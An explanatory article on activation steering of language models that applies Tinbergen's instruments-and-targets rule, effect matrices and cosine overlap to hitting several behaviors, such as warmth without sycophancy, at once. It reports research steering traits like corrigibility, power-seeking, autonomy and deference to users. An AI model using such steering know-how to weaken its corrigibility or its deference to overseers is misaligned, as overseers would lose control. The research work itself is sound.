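# How many independent steering instruments are needed to hit several behavioral targets at once

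## Steering a model toward several behaviors

Steering a language model means changing how it behaves while it is in use, without retraining it. An operator can do this with written instructions or by editing the numbers the model computes as it produces each word. Developers usually want more than one change. A therapy assistant, for example, should be warm toward the patient without being sycophantic, that is, without agreeing with whatever the patient believes or wants. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who feels low and wants to cheer up with ice cream. The unsteered model replied that some ice cream was fine and warned against overdoing it. Turning up sycophancy made the model simply agree. Turning up warmth and turning down sycophancy made it comfort the patient, go through the drawbacks,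 and suggest something healthier.

A developer might want to make a model warmer without making it more sycophantic. This is hard because a change that increases warmth often makes the model more agreeable too. Economists in the 1950s faced a similar problem when they asked how many policy tools a government needs to meet several goals at once. They found that a government can exactly meet as many goals as it has tools with independent effects. Applying that rule to a language model requires knowing what counts as a tool and what counts as a goal, and neither is obvious.

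Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, and sycophancy as affirming a user's stated beliefs whether or not they are correct. Under these definitions, at least, a reply can be very warm and still disagree completely with the user.

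### Activations and steering vectors

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Each prediction passes through a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the earlier ones. The intermediate result, a list of numbers for each token, is called an activation. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from 2023 that researchers still use for many steering experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token, according to *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026). The list passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering several values at once, describes it as a running representation that every layer reads and adds to. Editing it at a middle layer therefore affects all the later layers and, through them, the choice of words.

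It helps to picture an activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions and a behavior as a direction in that space. To find the direction, researchers collect activations on examples that show the behavior and on examples that show its opposite, average each group, and subtract:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The result v is a steering vector, and this recipe is the difference of means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built on it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, and later work treats their method as the standard starting point. They used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. They ran each question through the model twice, once ending in each letter, and recorded the activation at the letter. The two runs are otherwise identical, so the subject of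 the question mostly cancels. If "yes" were always (A), though, the vector would partly encode the letter A. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes the fix, which is to assign the letters at random. Averaging over hundreds of pairs also removes noise that remained in an earlier method, activation addition, which used a single pair.

Isolating warmth takes more care than isolating slang, because warm people tend to agree with others. Ogasawara and colleagues had language models write 1,000 sets of five replies, ranging from very cold to very warm, with instructions to keep the facts, the recommendation and the amount of agreement the same within each set. They built the warmth vector from the coldest and warmest replies. In 503 sets the correct reply had to contradict the user, and an automated review found that none of the replies in those sets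 endorsed the user's mistake.

To steer, the operator adds the vector to the activation at one chosen layer:

h′ = h + a v

Here h and h′ are the activations before and after the edit, and a is the steering strength. Suppose an activation had only two entries, and the warm replies averaged (3, 1) while the cold ones averaged (1, 0). Then v = (2, 1), and steering an activation of (0, 2) at strength 0.5 gives (1, 2.5). A negative strength pushes the activation in the opposite direction. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B Chat called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector at strength 2. At strength −2, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned the sugar and fat. Panickssery and colleagues' method, contrastive activation addition, applies the edit at every token after the user's prompt.

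Both the layer and the strength have to be found by trial and error. Raj tested four models of similar size and found that three steered best between about 35% and 52% of the way through their layers, and Qwen2.5 between 63% and 70%. Vectors differ in length, so a = 1 may be a strong push for one behavior and a weak one for another. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. Panickssery and colleagues found that large strengths damaged the text, so they limited the range.

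A steering vector's effect also depends on the activation it is added to and on what the later layers do with the result, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that on some inputs a vector does nothing or works backward, and argues that this happens when a straight line poorly describes how the model represents the behavior. The reported effect of a vector is thus an average over many prompts, and the effect on any one prompt may differ.

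### Prompts and retraining

The other way to steer a model is to put instructions in the prompt. Most chat models accept a system prompt, which is text the operator places before the conversation. An operator could use it to instruct a therapy assistant to be kind and to correct mistakes. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it gives coarser control. An operator can set a vector's strength to 0.7, but can only add, remove or replace an instruction.

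Prompts and steering vectors can have a larger effect together than either has alone. Panickssery and colleagues tested both on Llama 2 13B Chat for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept changes to itself. The model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 with neither, 0.79 with an encouraging system prompt, 0.83 with the vector, and 0.93 with both. The joint gain of 0.36 is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, 0.22 and 0.26. That may be only because a probability cannot go above 1, but it is a reason not to assume that effects add.

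Unlike prompts and vectors, retraining changes the model's parameters, the otherwise fixed numbers its layers calculate with. Prompts and vectors can then have different effects. Panickssery and colleagues found that on the original Llama 2 7B Chat, the sycophancy vector at strength 1 raised a judged sycophancy score from 0.58 to 1.26. Training the model on sycophantic multiple-choice answers oddly lowered the score for free-form replies to 0.00, and the vector at strength 1 left it there. On a model trained to refuse more, the refusal vector's effect changed sign, and adding the vector lowered the refusal score from 5.34 to 4.42. Effects measured on one version of a model therefore need to be measured again after retraining.

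Ibrahim and colleagues draw their main evidence from five models that they retrained to be warmer. The retrained models made more mistakes and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. This result does not automatically carry over to steering, but they also found a similar, though smaller and less consistent, drop in accuracy when they used only system prompts to ask for warmth.

### How a behavior becomes a number

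To steer a model toward behaviors such as warmth or sycophancy, an operator needs to measure each one as a number. The measure that takes the least compute uses the model's own answer probabilities. For questions with two options, Raj divides the probability of the option that shows the behavior by the combined probability of both, then averages over the questions. A rule-based measure searches the text for fixed patterns, such as "I cannot help" as a sign of refusal. A classifier is a model that sorts replies into categories such as harmful and harmless. For subtler behaviors, researchers mostly use a judge, a second language model that reads the reply and grades it. Ogasawara and colleagues gave their judge a definition of each behavior, asked for a score from 0 to 10, and told it to ignore whether the reply was factually correct.

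Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth differently. They used GPT-2, a small, old language model, to compute how likely each reply was after openings such as "My friend said" and after openings such as "The stranger said". The more likely a reply was after the friendly openings than after the others, the warmer they rated it. To measure sycophancy, they asked every question with and without a user's wrong belief attached ("I think the answer is London", about the capital of France) and calculated how much the belief raised the error rate. Questions that a model gets wrong either way cancel out, so ignorance does not count as sycophancy.

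Two measures of the same behavior can disagree by a lot. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), the judge classified 46.3% of 28,400 replies to harmless requests as refusals, while a text rule classified 34.4% as refusals, presumably because a model can decline without using any of the stock phrases. Raj's hallucination vectors had passed his multiple-choice tests, but in free-form writing the judged hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a four-point scale whether he added the vector or subtracted it. An operator who asks for "less hallucination" therefore needs to specify how it will be measured.

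Scores for steered text are also noisy. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites a check in which human raters' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with a judge model's, so the judge was about as good as a person, but neither was very precise. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), two judges measured nearly the same average gain from one method, 15.25% and 15.42%, but agreed on only 59.2% of individual comparisons. Averages over thousands of replies therefore seem trustworthy. With twenty replies per setting, a sycophancy score could easily rise by chance while the operator was adjusting warmth, making it look as if the adjustment had caused the rise.

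Overlap between measures is the harder problem, because more data does not fix it. One cause is the halo effect, where a good impression on one trait raises the scores on others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this effect in twelve model judges that graded essays on several traits. The errors in their trait scores still correlated at 0.264 on average after a statistical correction for essay quality. Some trained human raters did about as badly. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that judges also react to length and format. Length is a concern for warmth because, in the warmth examples of Ogasawara and colleagues, the very warm reply was longer than the very cold one 79.5% of the time, despite their efforts to prevent it.

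In a hypothetical case, a warmth vector adds two points of warmth and no sycophancy, but it also lengthens the replies, and the sycophancy judge scores the longer replies half a point higher. The vector would then appear to add half a point of sycophancy, and scoring more replies would not remove the error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an error that varies with the treatment biases the comparison instead of adding noise to it.

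The link that Ibrahim and colleagues found between warmth training and mistakes holds up fairly well against this worry. Their warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals, but correcting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 percentage points. They also scored warmth and correctness by unrelated methods, which makes a shared error less likely.

### Targets, instruments and what must stay the same

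A target is a behavior, measured as a number, with a desired value. An instrument is anything the operator can set separately, such as the strength of one steering vector or whether the prompt includes a particular instruction. Two instructions that the operator always switches on together count as one instrument. An off-target effect is a change in a behavior that the operator did not mean to change.

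For vectors there is also a measure of how alike two instruments are before anyone tries them out. The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It equals 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If the invented warmth vector is (2, 1) and an equally invented sycophancy vector is (1, 2), the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. Adding the whole warmth vector then moves the activation 80% as far in the sycophancy direction as adding the sycophancy vector itself would. Real vectors overlap too. In Llama 3.2 3B, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured 0.46 between a casual and an empathetic tone and −0.45 between a concise and an expert one. But a cosine describes vectors inside the model, and an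 off-target effect is something that shows up in the replies. Raj found that the first predicts the second only loosely.

A request to make a model warmer and leave everything else as it was has one target for warmth and another for each behavior that must stay at its present value. If the warmth vector changes one of those behaviors, another instrument has to push it back. Some of these behaviors are easy to overlook. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction for steering sycophancy overlapped almost equally with the model's representations of sycophantic agreement and of agreement with true statements. Subtracting such a vector could make a therapy assistant less willing to agree with patients who are right.

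Raj's experiment shows that steering can worsen behaviors left off the list. He accepted only steering strengths at which scores on three benchmarks (general knowledge, school science and common-sense reasoning) did not drop by more than a set amount. With that limit at 3 percentage points, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems outside the protected list, fell by 10.24 points on average. The size of this drop is uncertain because he used only 64 of the problems, and the result was compatible with no change in 42 of the 56 steering conditions. The increase in perplexity, the other unprotected measure, is more convincing. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, rose by 6.63% on average over more than 32,000 tokens per model, and it rose more with stronger steering.

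Raj's limit is looser than a strict target because it allows a small loss. "No more sycophantic" is also loose, because the developer would be happy to see sycophancy fall. This slack can make the problem easier. But the therapy assistant still has five requirements: more warmth, no increase in sycophancy, agreement with patients who are right, the same factual accuracy, and the same refusals of dangerous requests. A developer with only a warmth vector has one instrument for meeting all five.

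## The rule that instruments must match targets

The economists' rule comes from Jan Tinbergen. Economists normally use a model of the economy to calculate how given tax rates and public spending will affect employment and prices. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, Tinbergen (1952) used the same equations in reverse, starting with the desired employment and prices and solving for the tax rates and spending.

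The rule comes mostly from counting equations and unknowns. Suppose a model has five equations that together determine five variables: employment, prices, the trade balance, consumption and investment. If the government chooses target values for employment and the trade balance, three variables are still unknown, so the five equations can also determine the settings of two policy instruments. If it also fixes prices, only two variables remain unknown, and it needs three instruments. Each added target leaves one fewer unknown variable, so the government needs one more instrument.

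With fewer instruments than targets, the equations usually have no solution, and Tinbergen calls the policy inconsistent or contradictory. With as many instruments as targets, the policy is normally determinate: exactly one combination of settings works. With more instruments than targets, many combinations work, so Tinbergen calls the policy indeterminate, and the government has to specify its target more exactly.

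Economists also count as targets the things a government wants to keep unchanged. In *Problems of planning economic policy*, Tinbergen (1998) lists full employment, balance-of-payments equilibrium, a stable price level, an unchanged distribution of income and a set level of investment as typical short-term targets. Stable prices and an unchanged distribution correspond to "no more sycophantic" in a developer's list of targets. Tinbergen concedes that fixed targets are a simplification, because the real aim is the greatest possible welfare. Governments know too little to calculate that, so they pick numbers and assume that these come close. A developer who asks for ten more points of warmth is likewise picking a number and assuming that it comes close to the real aim.

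### The effect matrix and its rank

Nothing in the counting argument depends on the subject being an economy. To carry it over to steering, though, one has to assume that each instrument's effect is proportional to its setting and that the effects of different instruments add up. For a language model this is only an approximation. Under it,

y = y₀ + Bu

Here y is the list of target values, y₀ is the same list with every instrument at zero, and u is the list of instrument settings. B is the effect matrix, whose entry in row i, column j is the change in target i per unit of instrument j. To reach the desired values y\*, the operator must find settings u that satisfy Bu = y\* − y₀.

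In an invented example, a developer has a warmth vector and a sycophancy vector, with these effects in points per unit of strength:

| | Warmth vector | Sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|
| Change in warmth | 10 | 5 |
| Change in sycophancy | 6 | 9 |

The developer wants ten more points of warmth and no change in sycophancy. The warmth vector alone, at strength 1, delivers the warmth but adds 6 points of sycophancy. With both vectors, at strengths u₁ and u₂, the equations are

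10u₁ + 5u₂ = 10

6u₁ + 9u₂ = 0

and the solution is u₁ = 1.5 and u₂ = −1. The warmth vector adds 15 points of warmth and 9 of sycophancy, and subtracting the sycophancy vector takes away 5 and 9. The developer has to overshoot on warmth because the correction removes some of it. Neither vector "belongs" to one target, and a developer who tuned the warmth vector for warmth alone, and only then looked at sycophancy, would have stopped at strength 1.

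Each column of B can be drawn as an arrow on a plane, with the change in warmth on the horizontal axis and the change in sycophancy on the vertical axis. Here the arrows are (10, 6) and (5, 9). Changing an instrument's setting moves the outcome forward or backward along that instrument's arrow. Because the two arrows don't lie on one line, combining moves along both can reach any point on the plane, and so any pair of targets. If they did lie on one line, the outcome could only move along that line.

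The rank of B is the number of dimensions its columns span. With m targets, every combination of target values is reachable exactly when the rank is m. If the rank is lower, the reachable outcomes form a line, a plane, or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and nearly all combinations of target values lie outside it. A developer with too few instruments can still hit every target if the desired values happen to lie on it.

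A matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of columns, so hitting m arbitrary targets takes at least m instruments. This counting rule is necessary but not sufficient. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011), in *The theory of economic policy*, add that m of the instruments must be linearly independent, which makes the condition sufficient. This means that none of those m instruments has effects that a combination of the others could reproduce.

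Suppose the sycophancy vector in the example adds only 3.2 points of sycophancy per unit instead of 9. The rank is still 2 and a solution still exists, but it is now u₁ = 16 and u₂ = −30. The warmth vector adds 160 points of warmth, and the sycophancy vector removes 150 of them. If the sycophancy vector instead adds 3 points of sycophancy per unit, both vectors add 0.6 points of sycophancy for every point of warmth, so the rank falls to 1 even though there are still two instruments and two targets. No setting hits both targets, because sycophancy minus 0.6 times warmth keeps its starting value at every setting.

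With an extra instrument, infinitely many combinations can hit the targets, which is Tinbergen's indeterminate policy. If the developer adds a vector for tactful disagreement to the original table, and each unit of it adds 5 points of warmth and removes 3 of sycophancy, the old solution still works with the tact vector at zero. Another solution sets the warmth vector to 0.5, the tact vector to 1 and the sycophancy vector to zero. The developer could use this freedom to protect a third behavior, such as agreement with patients who are right, as long as the matrix of the three vectors' effects on the three behaviors has rank 3.

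Acocella and colleagues limit the condition to a system that does not react to the policy. This restriction caused economists a lot of trouble, because businesses and workers change their behavior when they expect a policy, and the effects the government measured earlier may no longer apply. A model with fixed parameters does not adapt to the operator's settings in this way, so the assumption is safer for a single reply than it is in economics. But users do react. Patients who find an assistant warmer might ask it for more reassurance, and their prompts would then differ from those on which the developer measured B.

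### Fiscal and monetary policy as one instrument

Economic policy has a well-known case of having enough instruments that are not independent. Governments and central banks have two standard ways to manage short-run demand, fiscal policy (taxes and public spending) and monetary policy (mainly interest rates). Their two usual targets are full employment and stable prices. Tobin (1990), in *On the theory of macroeconomic policy*, argues that the two instruments cannot achieve both targets because they are collinear, meaning that they change employment and prices in the same proportion, apart from small and passing effects on exchange rates.

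This is roughly because both policies work by changing how much people and businesses spend in total. Higher spending creates jobs and also pushes up prices, whether it comes from a tax cut or from cheaper loans. A government can replace some of one policy with the other, but the swap cannot increase employment while keeping prices the same, as in the example with 6 and 3.

Tobin adds that the mix of the two policies does affect the composition of output, such as the split between investment and consumption. The same two instruments could therefore have rank 2 if the targets were employment and investment, because rank depends on the targets as well as the instruments. Similarly, two steering vectors that cannot separate warmth from sycophancy may work well for separating warmth from reply length.

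### Separate paths from instruments to targets

Sometimes the numbers in B are unknown, but we can still sketch what influences what, drawing each quantity as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. *Controllability and the theory of economic policy* (1990) applies this to Tinbergen's problem. A static economic model is structurally controllable if and only if there are paths from the instruments to the targets, one for each target, that share no points.

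The largest number of separate paths is linked to the earlier condition because it equals the generic rank, which is the rank the matrix has for almost all strengths of the arrows. *Informativity and Identifiability for Identification of Networks of Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for systems that change over time. *Functional target controllability of networks* (2019) interprets the number of separate paths as the number of independent ways the inputs can act on the outputs.

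Suppose that both vectors in the example affect the replies only through one quantity inside the model, roughly eagerness to please. The warmth vector raises it by 2 per unit and the sycophancy vector by 1. Each unit of eagerness adds 5 points of warmth and 3 of sycophancy. Multiplying along the paths gives 10 and 5 for warmth and 6 and 3 for sycophancy, which is the matrix for which no setting works. Neither different numbers nor ten more vectors that act through eagerness would help, because every path would still run through the same point and the rank would be at most 1. *Identifiability of dynamical networks with partial node measurements* (2018) states the general relation that the largest number of separate paths equals the smallest number of points whose removal would cut all connections. To get around a bottleneck, the developer needs an instrument that reaches one of the targets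 by another route, perhaps an edit at a later layer.

A bottleneck is almost as bad when a little of the influence bypasses it. If the sycophancy vector also has a direct effect on sycophancy of 0.2 points per unit, its total effect is 3.2. Two separate paths now exist, one from the warmth vector through eagerness to warmth and one straight from the sycophancy vector to sycophancy. This satisfies the graph condition, but the required settings are 16 and −30. This seems the more realistic worry for language models. Each layer passes on thousands of numbers, so it would be surprising if all influence on two behaviors ran through a single number, but most of it might.

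One experiment may be evidence for a bottleneck. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, made vectors for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference to the user. In 50 test scenarios, the agent could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. At strength 2, all five vectors raised the autonomy score and lowered the deference score, even the vector for deference. For every vector, some other trait changed at least as much as the target trait. Yet the vectors barely overlapped, with cosine similarities of at most 0.086. Yap concludes that they all mainly affect one underlying disposition, whether to act or ask the user, but leaves open whether this is a real bottleneck or a result of how the traits were measured.

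The autonomy and deference scores are mirror images, because an agent counted as autonomous if it never asked the user and as deferential if it asked at least once. A developer who listed both as targets would really have only one, and no instrument could raise both scores. An agent that did nothing also counted as autonomous. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on the autonomy score, 1.29 standard deviations each, but they mostly stopped the agent from asking without making it do anything else.

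If the bottleneck is strict, the ratio between any two effects should be the same for every vector, like the 0.6 in the example. Yap's autonomy vector raised the tool-use score by 1.00 standard deviations and the autonomy score by 0.94, a ratio of about 1.1. For the persistence vector, the effects were 0.25 and 1.29, a ratio of about 0.2. That difference is large even for a sample of 50 scenarios, although an effect that levels off at high strength could produce some of it. The vectors also led to different kinds of action, much as Tobin's policies lead to different kinds of output. Under the autonomy vector, 48% of the agent's tool calls ran code and 44% searched the web. Under the tool-use vector, at strength 3, 88% were web searches. So the five vectors share much of their effect but do not look like a single instrument.

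### When there are thousands of instruments

The counting rule constrains governments, which have only a handful of instruments, but it rarely constrains an operator with access to a model's activations. The model in Yap's experiment has 2,048 numbers per token at each layer, and the operator can add a vector in any direction in that space, at any strength. In principle, this gives the operator 2,048 instruments at one layer.

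Even the rank condition looks easy to meet if the operator can use every dimension of activation space. For small edits, each behavior has one direction along which it rises fastest, and an added vector affects the behavior only to the extent that it points along this direction. Two behaviors are then separable unless their directions lie on the same line. For five behaviors, the five directions must be linearly independent. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, they would be dependent only if the model computed the behaviors from fewer than five shared quantities. Suitable instruments therefore probably exist, but the operator still has to find them, and in practice operators use the vectors they have managed to extract from examples.

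Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured what amounts to the effect matrix for 67 behaviors in three models. They made a vector for each behavior and kept those that reliably changed their target behavior, which left 52 vectors for each of two Gemma models and 47 for Qwen2.5 7B. They ran each vector at five strengths and sampled four replies per strength to each of 96 prompts. A judge model scored every reply on all 67 behaviors. For each vector and behavior, they fitted a straight line of score against strength for each prompt, and the average slope across prompts is one entry of the matrix. This takes 1,920 replies per vector, so a developer with two vectors could do the same with 3,840.

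A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. At one end of it, replies showed more initiative, more examples and more explanation, and at the other end they were terse. To estimate how many patterns mattered overall, Ong and colleagues used the participation ratio,

PR = (Σσₖ²)² / Σσₖ⁴

where each σₖ, a singular value of the matrix, measures the strength of one independent pattern of effects. If two patterns are equally strong and the others are absent, the ratio is 2. If one pattern does everything, it is 1. After putting the behaviors on a common scale, Ong and colleagues got values between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 when they shuffled the entries at random.

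About 50 vectors may be able to control more than five behaviors, because the participation ratio gives little weight to weak patterns, while rank counts every pattern that is not exactly zero. The ratio is only 1.14 for the original warmth and sycophancy table, yet settings of 1.5 and −1 reach the target easily. For the version with 3.2, it is 1.0003. A low ratio means that the vectors have mostly similar effects. Whether the operator can use the remaining differences depends on how strongly the model can be steered before its text breaks down.

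The rank condition doesn't include this limit, since it allows settings of any size. In Yap's experiment, the autonomy vector worked at strengths 2 and 3, but at strength 5 the agent stopped making tool calls in all 50 scenarios. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) report an average coherence score of 49.3 for steered text, compared with about 88 for text produced by prompting instead. Ong and colleagues looked for the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed free of obvious damage. On the smaller Gemma model, this range was more than seven times as wide for some behaviors as for others.

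Suppose the developer in the example has to keep both strengths between −2 and 2. With the original effects, the developer can raise warmth by at most 13.3 points without changing sycophancy, which is enough for the target of 10 but not for one of 15. With 3.2 in place of 9, the maximum is two-thirds of a point. Both matrices have rank 2, but with the second the developer can reach neither target.

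### Ceilings demand less than fixed values

So far the developer has wanted sycophancy to stay exactly where it was. A ceiling of "no more sycophantic than now" would also allow a drop. On the sheet of paper, the exact targets are a single point, at 10 points of warmth and 0 of sycophancy. With the ceiling, every point on the line running down from there is acceptable too. If the developer would also accept more than 10 points of warmth, the acceptable outcomes fill a quarter of the sheet.

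With the original effects, the ceiling allows many solutions instead of one. The developer can set the warmth vector to any strength of 1.5 or more, then choose the sycophancy vector's strength to keep the gain in warmth at 10. For example, strengths of 2 and −2 add 10 points of warmth and remove 6 points of sycophancy.

A single instrument can be enough when one of the requirements is a ceiling. The tact vector at strength 2 also adds 10 points of warmth, and it lowers sycophancy by 6 points, which a ceiling on sycophancy allows. If sycophancy had to stay at a fixed value, the developer would need a second instrument to raise it again, even though nobody wants more sycophancy. Tinbergen's count applies to exact values, so a developer who treats every requirement as exact will overestimate how many instruments are needed.

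How much a ceiling on sycophancy helps depends on the signs of the effects. In the version where no setting works, ten points of warmth always bring six points of sycophancy, so a ceiling doesn't help. If the two vectors lowered sycophancy by 6 and 3 points instead of raising it, they would still be collinear, but either one alone could reach the warmth target and stay under the ceiling. In the version with 3.2, the ceiling still requires a strength of at least 16 for the warmth vector. Allowing sycophancy to rise by 3 points would reduce the settings to 8.5 and −15, which are still far outside the limits.

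All five requirements for the therapy assistant can take this looser form. One vector could in theory meet them all if its effect on each had the right sign, though a warmth vector seems unlikely to do that.

### Where the effect matrix holds

The matrix B describes a model's response near the strengths and prompts at which the operator measured it. Ong and colleagues found that straight lines fitted fairly well within their ranges of usable strength. A test for curvature was positive in 12% to 23% of prompt groups, depending on the model, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Allowing a curve typically explained another 6 to 7.5 percentage points of the variance.

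Beyond those ranges a straight line can be badly wrong. Yap counted the agent's actions other than asking the user. The average per scenario was 0.30 without steering. With the autonomy vector, it was 0.88 at strength 1, 2.10 at strength 2, 1.92 at strength 3 and 0 at strength 5. A line through the values for no steering and strength 2 would have predicted 4.8 at strength 5.

Mild curvature is easier to deal with. Suppose the warmth vector's effect on sycophancy is 6u₁ + u₁², which is about 6 points per unit at low strength. The settings 1.5 and −1 then leave sycophancy 2.25 points too high. When the developer measures the effects again around those settings, they find that the warmth vector adds 9 points of sycophancy per unit instead of 6. Solving the equations again with this figure changes the settings by +0.25 and −0.5, to 1.75 and −1.5, which leaves an error of only 0.06 points.

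The formula also assumes that effects add, but in the corrigibility test on Llama 2 the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. So a developer who has measured each instrument alone should also test the final combination.

The choice of prompts is harder to correct for. Each entry in the matrix of Ong and colleagues is an average over six kinds of prompt, including coding problems, creative writing, emotional support and borderline harmful requests. They also checked whether a vector's effect differed consistently between these kinds. On the smaller Gemma model, the differences measured on one half of the prompts correlated at only 0.28 with those measured on the other half, so with 16 prompts of each kind, most of the apparent differences were noise. The averages were much more stable, but an average that includes coding problems may be a poor guide to how a vector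 affects a therapy assistant. The developer of such an assistant would do better to measure B on a large set of conversations with patients.

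## When correlated directions prevent separate control

In the earlier invented example, the warmth vector (2, 1) and the sycophancy vector (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.8. A developer can still change warmth alone, but the closer the cosine is to 1, the larger the total edit must be. Separate control becomes impossible only when the two directions lie on one line.

### The smallest edit that changes one reading

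Let w and s be the warmth and sycophancy directions, each scaled to length 1, with cosine c. The product w · h gives the distance that an activation h extends in the warmth direction. This number is the warmth reading, and s · h is the sycophancy reading. The developer needs an edit d that raises the warmth reading by 1 and leaves the sycophancy reading unchanged:

w · d = 1

s · d = 0

Any part of d at right angles to both directions would make the edit longer without changing either reading. The shortest edit is therefore a mix of the two directions, d = aw + bs. Since w · w and s · s equal 1 and w · s equals c, the conditions become a + bc = 1 and ac + b = 0. Solving them gives

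d = (w − cs) / (1 − c²)

The length of w − cs is √(1 − c²), so

‖d‖ = 1 / √(1 − c²)

| Cosine | Length of smallest edit | Amount of w added | Amount of s subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.46 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.58 |
| 0.87 | 2.03 | 4.11 | 3.58 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| 1 | no such edit | – | – |

A cosine of 0.46, which Ghasemi and colleagues measured between a casual and an empathetic tone, makes the edit only 13% longer than it would be for perpendicular directions. At 0.87, which Ogasawara and colleagues measured between power-seeking and a willingness to coordinate with other AIs, the edit has to be twice as long as for perpendicular directions. At 0.99, the developer adds about 50 units of one direction and subtracts about 50 of the other, which mostly cancel and leave a net edit of length 7.1. At 1, w · d and s · d are always equal, so no edit can make one of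 them 1 and the other 0. Opposed directions lengthen the edit as much as similar ones, since the length depends only on c².

### Three or more directions

For k directions, let V be the matrix with the unit directions as its columns, and let G = VᵀV. The entries of G are the cosines between the directions, with ones on the diagonal. If t lists the desired changes in the readings, the shortest edit that produces them is

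d = VG⁻¹t

The shortest steering vector that raises reading i by 1 without changing the others has a length equal to the square root of the i-th diagonal entry of G⁻¹. With two directions, that entry is 1/(1 − c²), as before.

With more than two directions, checking them only in pairs can be misleading. Suppose warmth and agreement are at right angles, and a third direction, praise, has a cosine of 0.7 with each. For any pair, changing one behavior by one unit while holding the other fixed takes an edit of length 1.4 at most. But changing praise by one unit while holding both of the others fixed requires a length of 7.1, and changing warmth while holding agreement and praise fixed requires 5.0. The praise direction lies almost entirely in the plane of the other two, so only a small component of it can change praise without affecting them.

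Real sets of traits show a milder version of this. Using the cosines that Ogasawara and colleagues report, the formula gives an edit length of 2.0 for changing power-seeking while holding coordination fixed, and about 2.7 when corrigibility and wealth-seeking are also held fixed. Protecting another behavior can never make the edit shorter. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) computes the matrix G for seven traits to correct for their overlap while tracking how training changes a model. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility had positive cosines with one another on average, and so did sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The average cosine between the two groups was negative. If this is typical, developers will often be trying to separate traits that cluster together.

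### How close the instruments are to losing a dimension

The same question arises for the effect matrix B, which describes replies instead of readings. The singular values of B measure the degree of separate control, whereas its rank shows only whether separate control is possible. The settings of two instruments with u₁² + u₂² = 1 form a circle, which B maps to an ellipse of outcomes. The singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. For the original warmth and sycophancy table, they are 15.0 and 4.0. Replacing the 9 with 3.2 changes them to 13.1 and 0.15, so the ellipse is nearly flat. Replacing the 9 with 3 reduces the smaller singular value to 0, and the ellipse collapses to a line segment.

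The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It is 3.8 for the original table, 86 for the version with 3.2, and infinite for the version with 3. For two unit directions with a positive cosine c between them, it equals √((1 + c)/(1 − c)), which gives 3.8 when c is 0.87 and 14.1 when c is 0.99.

The smallest singular value is also the size of the smallest change to the matrix that would lower its rank, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the entries. A change of size 0.15 is enough to make the version with 3.2 lose its second dimension. A developer whose estimates are uncertain by a few tenths of a point therefore can't tell whether those two vectors are two instruments or one.

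Both measures depend on the units. Scoring warmth from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 changes the condition number without changing the model. Before comparing sets of instruments, it makes sense to scale the targets so that one point matters about equally on each, and the instruments so that one unit of each uses about the same share of its safe range.

### Why large corrections fail in practice

In theory, settings of 16 and −30 work as well as 1.5 and −1, but one problem is that they magnify measurement error. If the sycophancy vector really adds 3.3 points of sycophancy per unit instead of the estimated 3.2, the settings 16 and −30 miss the sycophancy target by 3 points. In the original table, where the vector's setting is −1, the same error would cause a miss of 0.1. Measuring again may not help, because a small change in the estimate changes the solution a lot. An estimate of 3.1 gives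 settings of 31 and −60, and an estimate of 3.3 gives 11 and −20.

Errors in the estimated directions also have larger effects when the directions are more correlated. If the estimated sycophancy direction is off by five degrees, an edit meant to leave the sycophancy reading unchanged can shift it by up to 0.087 times the length of the edit. For a warmth change of 1, that shift is at most 0.10 when the cosine between the warmth and sycophancy directions is 0.46, 0.18 when it is 0.87, and 0.62 when it is 0.99. At a cosine of 0.99, the two directions are only eight degrees apart, so a five-degree error is more than half the angle between them.

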